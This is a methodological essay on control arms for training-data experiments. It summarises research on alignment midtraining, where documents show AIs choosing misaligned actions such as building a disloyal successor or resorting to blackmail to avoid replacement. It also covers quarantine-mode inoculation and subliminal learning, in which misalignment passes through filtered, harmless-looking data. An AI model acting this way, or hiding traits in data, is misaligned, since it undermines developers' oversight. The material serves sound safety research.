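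The third arm requires 50% more training runs. An experimenter who only wants to know the effect of the factor can leave out the original stories, just as RATE does not use the original grades. But the original stories show how much the rewriting matters, which helps indicate whether the result is likely to hold for the documents a developer would actually train on. Measuring the 3-point difference as reliably as the 6-point one would take about four times as many seeds.

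RATE's guarantee does not automatically carry over to training data interventions. A reward model grades each text separately, so the side effects of rewriting only have to cancel on average across the grades. A training run uses all the documents to produce one model with one rate of misbehaviour. The side effects must therefore be the same for the two rewritten sets, each taken as a whole, and their effect on the trained model must be additive with the effect of the factor.

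### When the third arm misleads

The design fails if removing the factor has different side effects from adding it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has evidence that removing an attribute is harder than adding one. On a 10-point quality scale, GPT-5 mini gave ordinary rewrites an average of 9.38 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. A second judge model found a similar gap. With the paper's method, which guides the rewriter with evidence about the attribute, the gap fell to about 0.3 points for both judges.

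One side effect of rewriting is a change in length. In the invented story, removing the lie cut 11 words and restoring it added 10, so the neutral version is about a fifth shorter than the restored one. If the same happened throughout the slice, the neutral arm would receive less text, and the experimenter would have to add other tokens or ask for longer neutral rewrites.

The restored stories have also gone through the rewriter twice and the neutral ones only once. This doesn't matter if the first rewrite already makes all the rewriter's usual changes. But if each pass removes more pronouns, the restored stories will have fewer of them than the neutral ones. To equalise the number of passes, the experimenter can paraphrase the neutral stories once more without changing their content.

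Another option is to make both sets from the original stories, telling the rewriter to keep the deception in one set and remove it in the other. The rewriter then never has to reconstruct a lie that is missing from its input. However, keeping the deception is easier than removing it, so the rewriter may reword the deceptive stories less. Yan and colleagues did something similar when they had one model write a careless and a cleaned version of each mathematics solution.

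Restoring the factor is harder for a story than for the first letter of a review. A rewriter given only the neutral version has no access to the original lie. It may invent a weaker one, or put back the lie but not the anger it caused, as in the story about Corvin. The comparison between the restored and neutral arms then underestimates the effect of deception, and the missing part wrongly counts as an effect of rewriting. In the invented results, some of the 3 points attributed to wording might be due to deception that the second rewrite failed to restore.

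The rewriter can also overshoot. Reber and colleagues cite an answer that calls bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup, although the dataset labels the answer's sentiment negative. GPT-4o made it more positive and then negative again, and the final version calls the soup disappointing. The original scored 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102, and the second 0.051. The double-rewrite estimate for this text reflects a much larger change in sentiment than undoing the first rewrite would require. Reber and colleagues advise using the method only where the attribute is well defined.

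Showing the rewriter the original while it restores the factor would help it reproduce the lie more accurately. But it might also copy the original's phrasing and tone, which would bring back the differences the design is meant to remove. The rewriter may also refuse to add deception or other harmful content. The experimenter then has to drop the document from all three arms, which narrows the slice further.

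A filter can catch only some of these failures. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to correct the biases of language models that act as judges. It considers faulty rewrites that pass its checks, whether they altered the content under evaluation or something else. Its bound on the resulting error grows with how often each fault occurs and how large it is. Classifier tests can check for remaining differences between the two rewritten sets.

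Even with perfect rewriting, the effect of deception could interact with style. Deception might have a strong effect in a vivid first-person story and a weak one in the rewriter's calm prose. Comparing the restored and neutral arms would then correctly measure the weak effect but underestimate the effect of deception in the original documents. To detect this, the experimenter would need a fourth set with the original wording but no deception. That set would be the ideal control and would make the rewrites unnecessary. Careful hand edits of a few hundred stories could approximate it well enough for a small fine-tuning experiment.

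### Keeping the random choices fixed

Some of the difference between a text and its rewrite is due to chance, since a language model asked for the same story twice will usually write two different ones. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) removes this source of variation. A model chooses each token at random, according to the scores it gives to all possible tokens. One way to do this is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and pick the token with the highest total. Once these random numbers are fixed, the text depends only on the model and the prompt.

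The researchers estimate what a sentence would have been if a slightly different model had written it. They draw random numbers that would have led the original model to write exactly that sentence, then run the altered model with the same numbers. If the alteration is irrelevant to the sentence, the text should stay the same. An experimenter could use this method to produce a slice and its control from two versions of a model that differ only in the target factor.

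It is hard to find an alteration that changes only one thing. Ravfogel and colleagues used MEMIT, a method for editing individual facts in a model's weights, to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They compared 500 pairs of sentences that began with the first words of random Wikipedia sentences, unrelated to the Louvre. The edit distance between the original and counterfactual sentences was still about 10 to 15%, even though MEMIT was the most precise of the methods they tested. A small change early in a sentence alters the context for every later word, so the two versions diverge even when generated with the same random numbers.

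When the sentences were about the Louvre, only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome, and other details changed as well. For example, a sentence in which Bernard le Gendre establishes the museum in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian establishes it in Rome in 1108. A control made this way would fail to change the target factor in almost half the documents and would change the founder and date in some of the others.

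## Synthetic documents matched to the added or removed slice

A rewriter has to keep most of a document and change the rest, and it often changes too much or too little. If a language model is writing the slice anyway, the experimenter can avoid this problem by having the same model write the control documents from scratch. The two sets then only need to match on average, with the same mix of formats, lengths, audiences and writing habits across many thousands of documents.

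### Crossing behaviours with document types

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline in detail. It started with a background text that told the generator about the world the documents are set in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then produced two lists. The first had 500 behaviours for each topic, and each entry gave a situation, what the AI does in it, who is harmed and how. The second had 100 document types, such as chat logs and terminal sessions, each with a voice, a length and an intended reader.

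Pairing every behaviour with every document type gives 50,000 combinations. Another model, Hermes 4 70B, wrote four documents for each combination and then revised each draft against a list of requirements. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that this kind of revision was among the most valuable steps in their pipeline. A program then discarded malformed documents. This left between 150,000 and 158,000 documents for each of three topics, averaging just under 600 tokens each.

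To make a control, the experimenter replaces the list of behaviours and reuses everything else. In a slice about deceptive AIs, one behaviour might be denying having copied files to a backup server, and its counterpart in the control could be copying the files on request. The generator should produce the list of document types without access to the behaviours. Otherwise it may use incident reports for the lies and user manuals for the backups, and the two sets would differ in format.

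Writing the behaviours in pairs also helps, because the experimenter can then drop the counterpart of any document that the generator refuses to write. Both arms should receive the same number of tokens.

The control arm can contain three kinds of text, and each leaves different things unmatched:

| Control | Example for a slice about deceptive AIs | What differs besides the deception |
|---|---|---|
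| Opposite claims | AIs in the same situations tell the truth | The control promotes honesty |
| Neutral documents from the same pipeline | AIs copy files and nobody has a reason to lie | The situations, to some extent |
| Unrelated natural text | Web pages about cookery or sport | Topic, format and author |

Documents that make the opposite claim are the easiest to match closely, because both sets can use the same situation. Their drawback, as with any flipped label, is that the control has an effect of its own.

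### Aligned and misaligned AIs in the same situations

Tice and colleagues used opposite claims on a large scale. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. Each of their 4,174 test questions puts an AI in a situation with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

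For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, generators produced an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and 2,780 in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents also explain why the AI avoided the alternative, so both sets discuss both options. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new situations.

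The first four rows of the table show the four arms of the main experiment. In two of them, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. The last two rows are from a further experiment that added documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The figures are the rates of misaligned answers before any post-training.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
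|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Aligned documents at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The two arms with documents throughout training differ by 42 points on the article questions and 34 points on the textbook questions. They had the same kinds of situation and the same number of synthetic tokens, so the difference very probably comes from what the AIs in the documents chose to do. (This assumes that the two sets used the same generators in the same proportions. The main text of the paper lists six generators and an appendix lists two.)

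It is much harder to divide the 42 points between the two sets, because the unfiltered arm had no synthetic documents and none of the four main arms had neutral ones. Measured from the unfiltered arm, the misaligned documents added 6 points and the aligned documents removed 36. That sixfold difference could partly reflect the effect of adding synthetic documents of any kind.

Suppose neutral documents about AIs in the same situations would have brought the rate down to 30%, perhaps by making the model more familiar with this kind of dilemma. Then the misaligned choices would have added 21 points and the aligned choices would have removed 21, so the two effects would be equally large. The four results fit this possibility, but they also fit one in which neutral documents would have left the rate at 45% and the asymmetry is real.

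The asymmetry also depends on when the documents enter training. When they entered at the end, with about an eleventh as much synthetic text, the misaligned documents added 29 points and the aligned ones removed 44. The misaligned documents also had a large effect on the textbook questions, although they had none when spread throughout training.

Post-training made the results even harder to interpret. Without a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the unfiltered model gave misaligned answers to 35% of the article questions after post-training, compared with only 27% for the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Neutral documents might have had the same benefit, but only an arm with such documents could test this. Each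 arm was a single training run costing about $35,000, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

Results from two other sets of documents in the same paper suggest how closely a neutral control would need to resemble the test. One set was public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other was stories about a virtuous character named by a special token. Both reduced misalignment much less than the documents about specific dilemmas did.

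The rewritten books averaged about 169,000 tokens and the dilemma documents about 740, so the sets differ in far more than subject. Still, generating text that features a good AI is evidently not enough. Tice and colleagues think the dilemma documents may have worked better because they resemble the test questions or because they contain less plot and scenery. If the resemblance matters, a neutral control about everyday matters would be too unlike the test questions.

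### Replacing what a filter removes

The filtered arm raises the same problem for removal. Tice and colleagues filtered out documents that matched a list of terms, such as the name of an AI company, or a word like "robot" alongside one like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, so they were replaced with about 46.5 billion tokens of resampled text on subjects other than AI.

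Misalignment fell by 14 points on the article questions, but the filter had removed much more than stories about dangerous AIs. It deleted, for example, a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics. The fall came from removing nearly all discussion of AI and repeating some other text. Ignorance alone is unlikely to explain it, since a model that knew nothing about the subject would choose the misaligned option about half the time.

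A closer control would replace each deleted document with a synthetic one about AI that has the same format and length but omits the hostile claims. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 per billion tokens for some of their documents. At that price, 46.5 billion tokens would cost around $23,000, which is less than the cost of one of their training runs.

It would also replace human-written documents with generated ones. As with neutral rewrites, a third arm with generated replacements that keep the hostile claims could measure the effect of that change.

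The effect of filtering also depended on the other data. Filtering lowered misalignment by 14 percentage points when there were no aligned documents, but only by 5, from 9% to 4%, when aligned documents were present throughout. The second drop was smaller partly because a rate of 9% can't fall very far. A matched control that happens to reduce misalignment could likewise make the slice seem to have less effect than it would have in ordinary training data.

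### When both sets of documents help

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One arm was trained on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

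On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the aligned arm scored best and the misaligned arm worst, as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On seven tests of chat behaviour, both arms scored at least as well as the no-document baseline, and they scored about the same as each other on five. The aligned arm did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the misaligned arm did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests of the model acting as an agent, the average scores of the three arms did not differ significantly.

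In the misaligned arm, documents about badly behaved AIs improved the model's behaviour in conversation, and the improvement was similar to that in the aligned arm, which used documents about well-behaved AIs. This makes it hard to believe that reading about good behaviour caused the improvement, which must come from something the two sets have in common. An experimenter with only the aligned arm and the baseline would have attributed the improvement to the descriptions of good behaviour.

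OpenAI's suggested explanation is that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful answers. This would also fit Tice and colleagues' finding that misaligned documents were followed by better behaviour after post-training.

The documents may instead have made the models better at recognising tests, as the company's researchers acknowledge. The third arm received no text in place of the documents, so 340 million tokens of any other generated text might have had the same effect.

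Two more arms would help decide between these explanations. In the first, the documents would describe the same dilemmas but stop before the AI chooses. If salience explains the improvement in chat scores, these documents should raise the scores about as much as the originals did. In the second, the generated documents would use the same formats but cover a topic unrelated to AI. If they brought the same improvement, the extra training or the generator would be a better explanation.

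Under the salience explanation, a text about an AI dilemma can change the model by raising the subject, even if the text is neutral about which choice is right. If that effect is large, the experimenter has to decide whether to count it as part of the control or part of the factor under study.

### Documents about baking and a bridge

O'Brien and colleagues used documents on harmless subjects from a similar pipeline. They wanted to train a model on data that contains bad behaviour without making it behave badly in general. Their midtraining documents describe AIs that misbehave for research purposes in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, and behave well otherwise.

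The researchers midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, and then taught it to hold conversations. Next, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. Each example's system prompt placed the model in the special mode. They then tested the model without the token, hoping that the bad behaviour would appear only when the token was present.

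Four models trained on documents about unsafe behaviour in the mode: risky advice, rogue AIs, misuse, or a mixture of all three. Three others trained on documents about something harmless:

- **Baking:** in the mode, the AI relates every request to baking.
- **Golden Gate:** in the mode, the AI relates every request to the Golden Gate Bridge.
- **Parity:** the AI behaves equally well inside and outside the mode, even where misbehaviour would be plausible.

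The baking and bridge documents are the better neutral controls. They keep the idea that the AI acts strangely in the mode and normally elsewhere, and change only what the strange behaviour is. The parity documents contradict that idea, so they are closer to opposite claims. They also contain many examples of AIs behaving well under temptation, and examples of this kind greatly reduced misalignment in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

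The table gives the average fall in the rate of misaligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a baseline. The narrow test consists of requests for the kinds of advice in the fine-tuning data, and the broad figure covers six other tests.

| Midtraining documents | Narrow test | Broad tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe topics | 31.5 | 20.25 |
| Benign topics | 9.33 | 13.33 |
| Difference | 22.2 | 6.9 |
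| Benign fall as a share of unsafe fall | 30% | 66% |

About two-thirds of the broad improvement therefore also occurred with documents that don't describe AIs misbehaving in the mode. Without the benign arms, the whole 20-point improvement would have looked like the effect of teaching the model that misbehaviour belongs in that mode. On the narrow test, however, most of the improvement depends on the unsafe content.

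These shares are correct only if both rows use the same baseline, and they may not. O'Brien and colleagues measured the unsafe topics against a model with no intervention, which had no system prompt during fine-tuning, but they describe the benign figures only as relative to "the baseline". They also trained a model with the same system prompts as the others but no special documents, and it was at least as misaligned as the one without prompts. If the benign figures are relative to this second model, the true shares are probably the same or somewhat lower.

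The prompts alone can't explain why the benign arms improved, because the model with the same prompts but no dedicated token for the mode did not improve. Its tokeniser split the mode's name into several ordinary tokens. The benign arms had both the new token and generated documents that used it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have attached the bad advice to features of the training context, regardless of what the documents said about those features. When they put the token back into the system prompt, the models trained on benign documents became about as misaligned as those trained on unsafe ones. An arm with the new token scattered through ordinary text would test whether the documents need to give the token a meaning.

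Repeating the mixed unsafe arm with newly sampled documents gives a rough idea of the noise. The original model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time on the narrow test and 17% on the broad ones, and the repeat did so 26% and 19% of the time. The 22-point difference between unsafe and benign topics is far larger than these changes of 5 and 2 points. The 7-point difference is less certain, although it is an average over several models and so should vary less than a single run.

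### Where the safe and unsafe corpora differed

The two sets of documents differed in more than the behaviour. The three unsafe topics shared one background text, while each benign topic had its own. The shared text explains at length that researchers use the mode to study misaligned behaviour and keep it out of ordinary use. A background text about baking is unlikely to include that explanation, so documents based on it may lack the research setting as well as the harm.

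The prompt for the unsafe documents also required the AI's conduct to be "blatant, severe, and heinous". The prompt for the documents about cakes can't have included this instruction, so the unsafe documents were probably more dramatic too. A closer match would use the same background text for every topic, with a gap for the behaviour, and ask for equally extreme behaviour in the benign documents. For example, an AI that ruins a tax return by turning it into a recipe would be about as striking as one that gives reckless tax advice.

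The sets also differed in size. Each unsafe topic had 81 to 90 million tokens, and each benign topic had about 147 million. Every arm trained on 300 million tokens of documents, so a model with a single unsafe topic saw each document more than three times, while a model with a benign topic saw each one about twice. The benign sets contained 237,000 to 259,000 documents each. Four documents for each of 50,000 combinations would give at most 200,000, so some pipeline settings must have differed.

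These differences matter more for a second experiment, in which O'Brien and colleagues replaced fine-tuning on dangerous advice with reinforcement learning that rewarded it. The mixed unsafe documents kept misalignment near zero outside the mode in every run, but with the benign documents it often spread beyond the mode. The content of the documents therefore seems essential.

But each single unsafe topic also failed in at least one run. The mixture had about 262 million tokens of distinct text, more than any other arm, and the researchers suggest that this variety may explain its success. The matching control would be a mixture of the three benign topics, for which they already had 443 million tokens of documents. Another model, trained on a fresh sample of mixed documents about the same size, did much worse under reinforcement learning. The mixture's success may therefore be partly due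 to a lucky midtraining run.

The fine-tuning result did not hold at other model sizes either. For a 550-billion-parameter model from the same family, benign documents reduced misalignment about as much as unsafe ones. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the method did not work consistently. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the amount and type of data for the 120-billion-parameter model, so the others may have needed different settings. But the evidence so far that unsafe content matters comes from one model size and is strong only for the narrow test.

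### Unrelated text with the same number of tokens

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses both opposite claims and unrelated text as comparisons. Its synthetic documents are set in an invented world where AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. One set describes dispatchers who follow the Charter, a rulebook that ignores cost, and the other describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The control arm used the same number of tokens of ordinary text, taken from the data used to develop the language model OLMo 3.

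All the models then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the Charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) had already found that midtraining can affect what a model learns from ambiguous examples like these. Baines and colleagues tested the models on cases where the two rules pointed to different crews.

After 190 million tokens of midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the Charter in 90% of cases when trained on the Charter documents and in 5% when trained on the price documents. The control model, trained on neither set, followed it in 37%. This shows that the model already leaned towards the cheapest crew, which the two opposite arms alone could not show.

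The matched control is most useful for a second result from Baines and colleagues, who replaced 2% of the example assignments with ones that contradicted the midtraining documents. Models then followed the documents much less often, and the authors conclude that a small amount of conflicting data can override midtraining. The table compares each model with a control that had the same example assignments.

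| Midtraining documents | Contradictory examples | Choices that fit the documents | Same choices in the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | None | 90% | 37% | 53 points |
| Charter | 2% | 13% | 5% | 8 points |
| Lowest price | None | 92% | 55% | 37 points |
| Lowest price | 2% | 46% | 9% | 37 points |

The control supports the conclusion for the Charter documents, which lost nearly all of their effect, but not for the price documents. The contradictory examples lowered the rate by 46 points in both arms, so the price documents still made a difference of 37 points. The fall from 92% to 46% shows that the examples had a strong effect of their own, but not that they erased the effect of midtraining. Baines and colleagues note that this model was an exception. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the difference due to the price documents fell from 37 points to 6.

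Any generated documents about dispatchers might also have moved the control's 37%, and the effects of the two rules would then differ from those in the table. The Charter and price documents match each other better because they share a world and a set of generators, although the Charter documents covered twelve subtopics and the price documents eight. A set about the same ships and ports, with no rule for choosing crews, would complete the design.

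The control arms also give an estimate of noise. Baines and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model on four different amounts of unrelated text, from 5 to 190 million tokens. After the ambiguous examples, these models followed the Charter in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of cases. These rates show no clear trend with the amount of text, so much of the 17-point range is probably chance. Most arms had only one run, so differences of about 10 points in this setting are weak evidence of an effect.

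### Demonstrations and descriptions

The same pipeline can produce a control for one feature of the documents. About half of the Charter documents contain a worked example, in which a dispatcher applies the rules to particular crews, while the rest only discuss the rules. The generators could receive the same topic, document type and audience for both kinds, with only one instruction changed.

Baines and colleagues replaced every document containing a worked example with descriptive documents, keeping the number of tokens the same, and repeated the midtraining with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. After the ambiguous examples, the model followed the Charter in 37% of cases, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 22% with unrelated text. About 28 of the 43 points gained from midtraining therefore depended on the worked examples.

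They also tried a narrower version with larger models, replacing only the demonstrations of two rules that never decided the answer in the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining on the usual documents had raised correct use of these rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The replacement reduced the gain in both models.

This comparison isolates its factor better than most, because both sets of documents contain the same claims about the same world and come from the same generators. But the two kinds of document were not perfectly separated. In a sample pair of company memos, the worked example compares four crews and names the winner. The descriptive memo discusses the same rule in general terms, but it also includes a small demonstration, explaining which of two crews comes first when one has three deferrals and the other has one. If many of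 the descriptive documents contain similar demonstrations, removing demonstrations completely would have had a larger effect.

O'Brien and colleagues made a similar comparison between documents that quote an AI's misbehaviour and documents that only describe it. The documents with quotations worked better here too. However, the researchers had 262 million tokens with quotations and only 140 million without, and trained on 300 million tokens in each case. The model therefore saw each descriptive document about twice and most of the documents with quotations only once, so some of the advantage may have come from more varied text.

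## What the generator passes on to the trained model

How much the choice of generator matters depends on what a model learns from generated text. The model can pick up the generator's wording and formatting, and it may learn from a narrower range of text than people would have written. It can also acquire generator preferences that do not appear in the text.

### Wording and formatting

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified which model wrote new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For four smaller open models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text.

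Much of the signal is in the choice of words. Shuffling the words in each answer still left accuracy at 88.9% for the chat models. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on".

Rewording does not remove the signal that identifies the generator. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase all the answers, and a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the source model 91.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 91.8% when the answers were translated into Chinese and 58.1% when they were summarized in one paragraph. The same model did all the rewriting, so the remaining differences must come from the originals, probably from what they included and in how much detail. Running a slice and a control from different generators through a third model therefore can't make them comparable.

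Newer models are also recognisable. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a simpler classifier to tell eight models apart, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a version of DeepSeek-V4. It was right 81.4% of the time on the raw text and 71.9% after a full paraphrase. When they also cut the opening and closing words and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, it was still right 55.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These figures are lower than Sun and colleagues', but the classifier had more models to tell apart and far fewer texts to learn from, so they don't show that newer models write more alike.

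Closely related models are harder to tell apart. The same classifier distinguished the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 61.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sun and colleagues found that changes in how a single model samples its words are even harder to detect. Switching generators halfway through a project is therefore a much bigger risk to the match than changing one generator's settings.

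A classifier can show that texts differ, but only a training experiment can show that the differences carry over to a model trained on them. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier told the two models apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. The style of a fine-tuned model evidently depended more on which model wrote its training text than on its base model.

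It is less clear whether this affects a test of misbehaviour. Some habits may well matter because they suggest a particular kind of author. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, rewriting also made classifiers more likely to judge that authors were older and had stronger moral concerns. Suppose an experimenter compares human stories about deceptive AIs with neutral rewrites of them. If the rewrites sound as if a more principled person wrote them, training on them could improve the control model's behaviour, and the comparison would then overstate the harm done by the deception.

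### Less variety

Text from a single generator is also less varied than text from several. In Sun and colleagues' data, two answers to the same prompt scored 0.66 on a measure of shared words when they came from the same model and 0.50 when they came from different models.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared generated biographies with human ones and then trained on them. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human biographies divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote replacements, either by continuing the opening words of a real biography or by writing a new biography when given three examples.

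Vocabulary variety depended on temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. At low temperatures, the continuations had a clearly narrower vocabulary than the human biographies. At 0.9 they came close to the human level, and at 1.2 they exceeded it. But at most settings the continuations stayed closer in meaning to their openings than the human ones did. The biographies written from examples also had a varied vocabulary but were further in meaning from the human texts, so matching the range of words does not ensure that the content matches.

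Proskurina and colleagues next trained the model on its own biographies for five rounds, with a new set each time. They measured the gap between genders in how well the model recognised a person's profession. This gap was 13.2 on their scale after training on the human biographies. All 20 models trained on generated biographies had a larger gap, from 13.5 to 20.4. The changes followed existing stereotypes, linking nurses more strongly to women and professors more strongly to men.

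Most synthetic controls involve only one round of generation, and after one round the gap had already risen to between 15.8 and 17.5. Generated text may not have caused all of that rise. Training on the human biographies alone had raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, and more training on biographies of any kind might have raised it further.

Ordinary quality checks could easily miss a change like this. In one of the four versions of the experiment, the first round raised the gap by 2.7 while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.2 points.

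In a control, the main concern is the direction in which lost variety shifts the text, since random shifts would mostly add noise. A generator that tends to produce typical cases may fill a neutral control with its default portrayal of an AI, perhaps as polite and obedient. The control would then contain a mild version of the opposite claim, even though nobody requested it.

### Preferences that do not appear in the text

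In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they call subliminal learning. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and fine-tuned the original model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. As a control, they trained another student on numbers that the same model wrote without the instruction.

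Misbehaviour spread in the same way. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning about mathematics problems became misaligned, even though the researchers had kept only correct and harmless reasoning. They read many examples and asked language models to look for hidden traits, but neither method reliably found them. An experimenter can't rule out this kind of artifact by reading a sample of the documents.

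In their experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of that model but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because both started from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. If a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher. The reason is easiest to see for a student that learns by reducing squared error. Let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A training step with learning rate η then changes the student's weights by about

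η Jᵀ J d

The dot product of this step with d is η‖Jd‖², which can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, even when the input has nothing to do with the trait. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because most of the difference between their outputs then has other causes.

The theorem covers a single small step and a teacher whose weights have changed. A teacher that has only been instructed to love owls has the same weights as the student, so the theorem applies to that case by analogy at best.

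### Faithful paraphrases from a biased teacher

Paraphrases are closer than number sequences to the text in a matched control. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) looked for the effect in paraphrases with a fixed meaning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as microscopes. GPT-4.1 nano then paraphrased them, with a system prompt to love a particular animal and fill its answers with that love, and a request to preserve the meaning exactly.

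GPT-4o mini scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed any containing words associated with the animal, such as "ocean" for dolphins or "wing" for eagles. A second model, GPT-5 mini, rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed the first check.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 sentence-paraphrase pairs for each arm. In the neutral arm, the same model had written the paraphrases with no system prompt. The table shows how often each model named the animal when asked 50 questions about its preferences, with 200 answers to each question. In the last two rows, the original sentences criticised the animal.

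| Animal | Before fine-tuning | Neutral teacher | Teacher told to love it | Reported difference between teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 points |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 points |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 points |
| Dolphin, criticised | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.1 points |
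| Eagle, criticised | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 points |

The effect is large for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. In an earlier version of the experiment, there was also no clear effect for dogs or flies.

Training on paraphrases of sentences that criticise dolphins, including one that calls them "vicious bullies", still made the model fonder of dolphins. A few paraphrases had softened or reversed the criticism. For example, a sentence in favour of moving money out of dolphin budgets became one in favour of redirecting funds towards dolphins. But the second check found only seven such cases for dolphins, about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, which is too few to be a likely explanation for the effect.

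The neutral arm controls for everything the two sets share, including the original sentences, GPT-4.1 nano's usual style, the filters and the fine-tuning. This control was needed because the neutral paraphrases also raised the preference for eagles by 5.3 points and for elephants by 2.8. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the elephant-loving teacher seems to raise the preference for elephants by 5.4 points, but about half of that increase also occurred with the neutral teacher.

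This control is also imperfect, because the neutral teacher had no system prompt while the other had one that asked for enthusiasm. The dolphin-loving teacher used "your" 21 times and "enjoy" 8 times, compared with twice and once for the neutral one. These are tiny numbers in 10,000 paraphrases, but they suggest a slightly warmer tone. A closer control would be a teacher told to love something else, such as chess. If its student also became fonder of dolphins, the warmth would be responsible rather than the particular preference.

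The paper's confidence intervals account for variation between questions but not between training runs. The two neutral models in the eagle experiments, trained on different sentences, named the eagle 18.9% and 13.5% of the time. If separate runs can differ by 5 points, the three small effects might be due to chance, though the 19-point effect for dolphins is unlikely to be.

### Transfer between different models

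Most experimenters don't train the same model that writes their documents, so it matters whether traits can pass between different models. Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that they can't. Gisler and colleagues mention one contrary result, by Draganov and colleagues (2025), who found transfer between model families through ordinary prose. But that prose still had some associations with the trait, so its meaning may have carried the trait.

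Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small open models whose pretraining details are public. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them write numbers, and trained students on the numbers with many training settings. Control students trained on numbers from the unmodified teacher. The table shows how many students became more likely to name the animal than any control student did, and the median rise in probability among those students.

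| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

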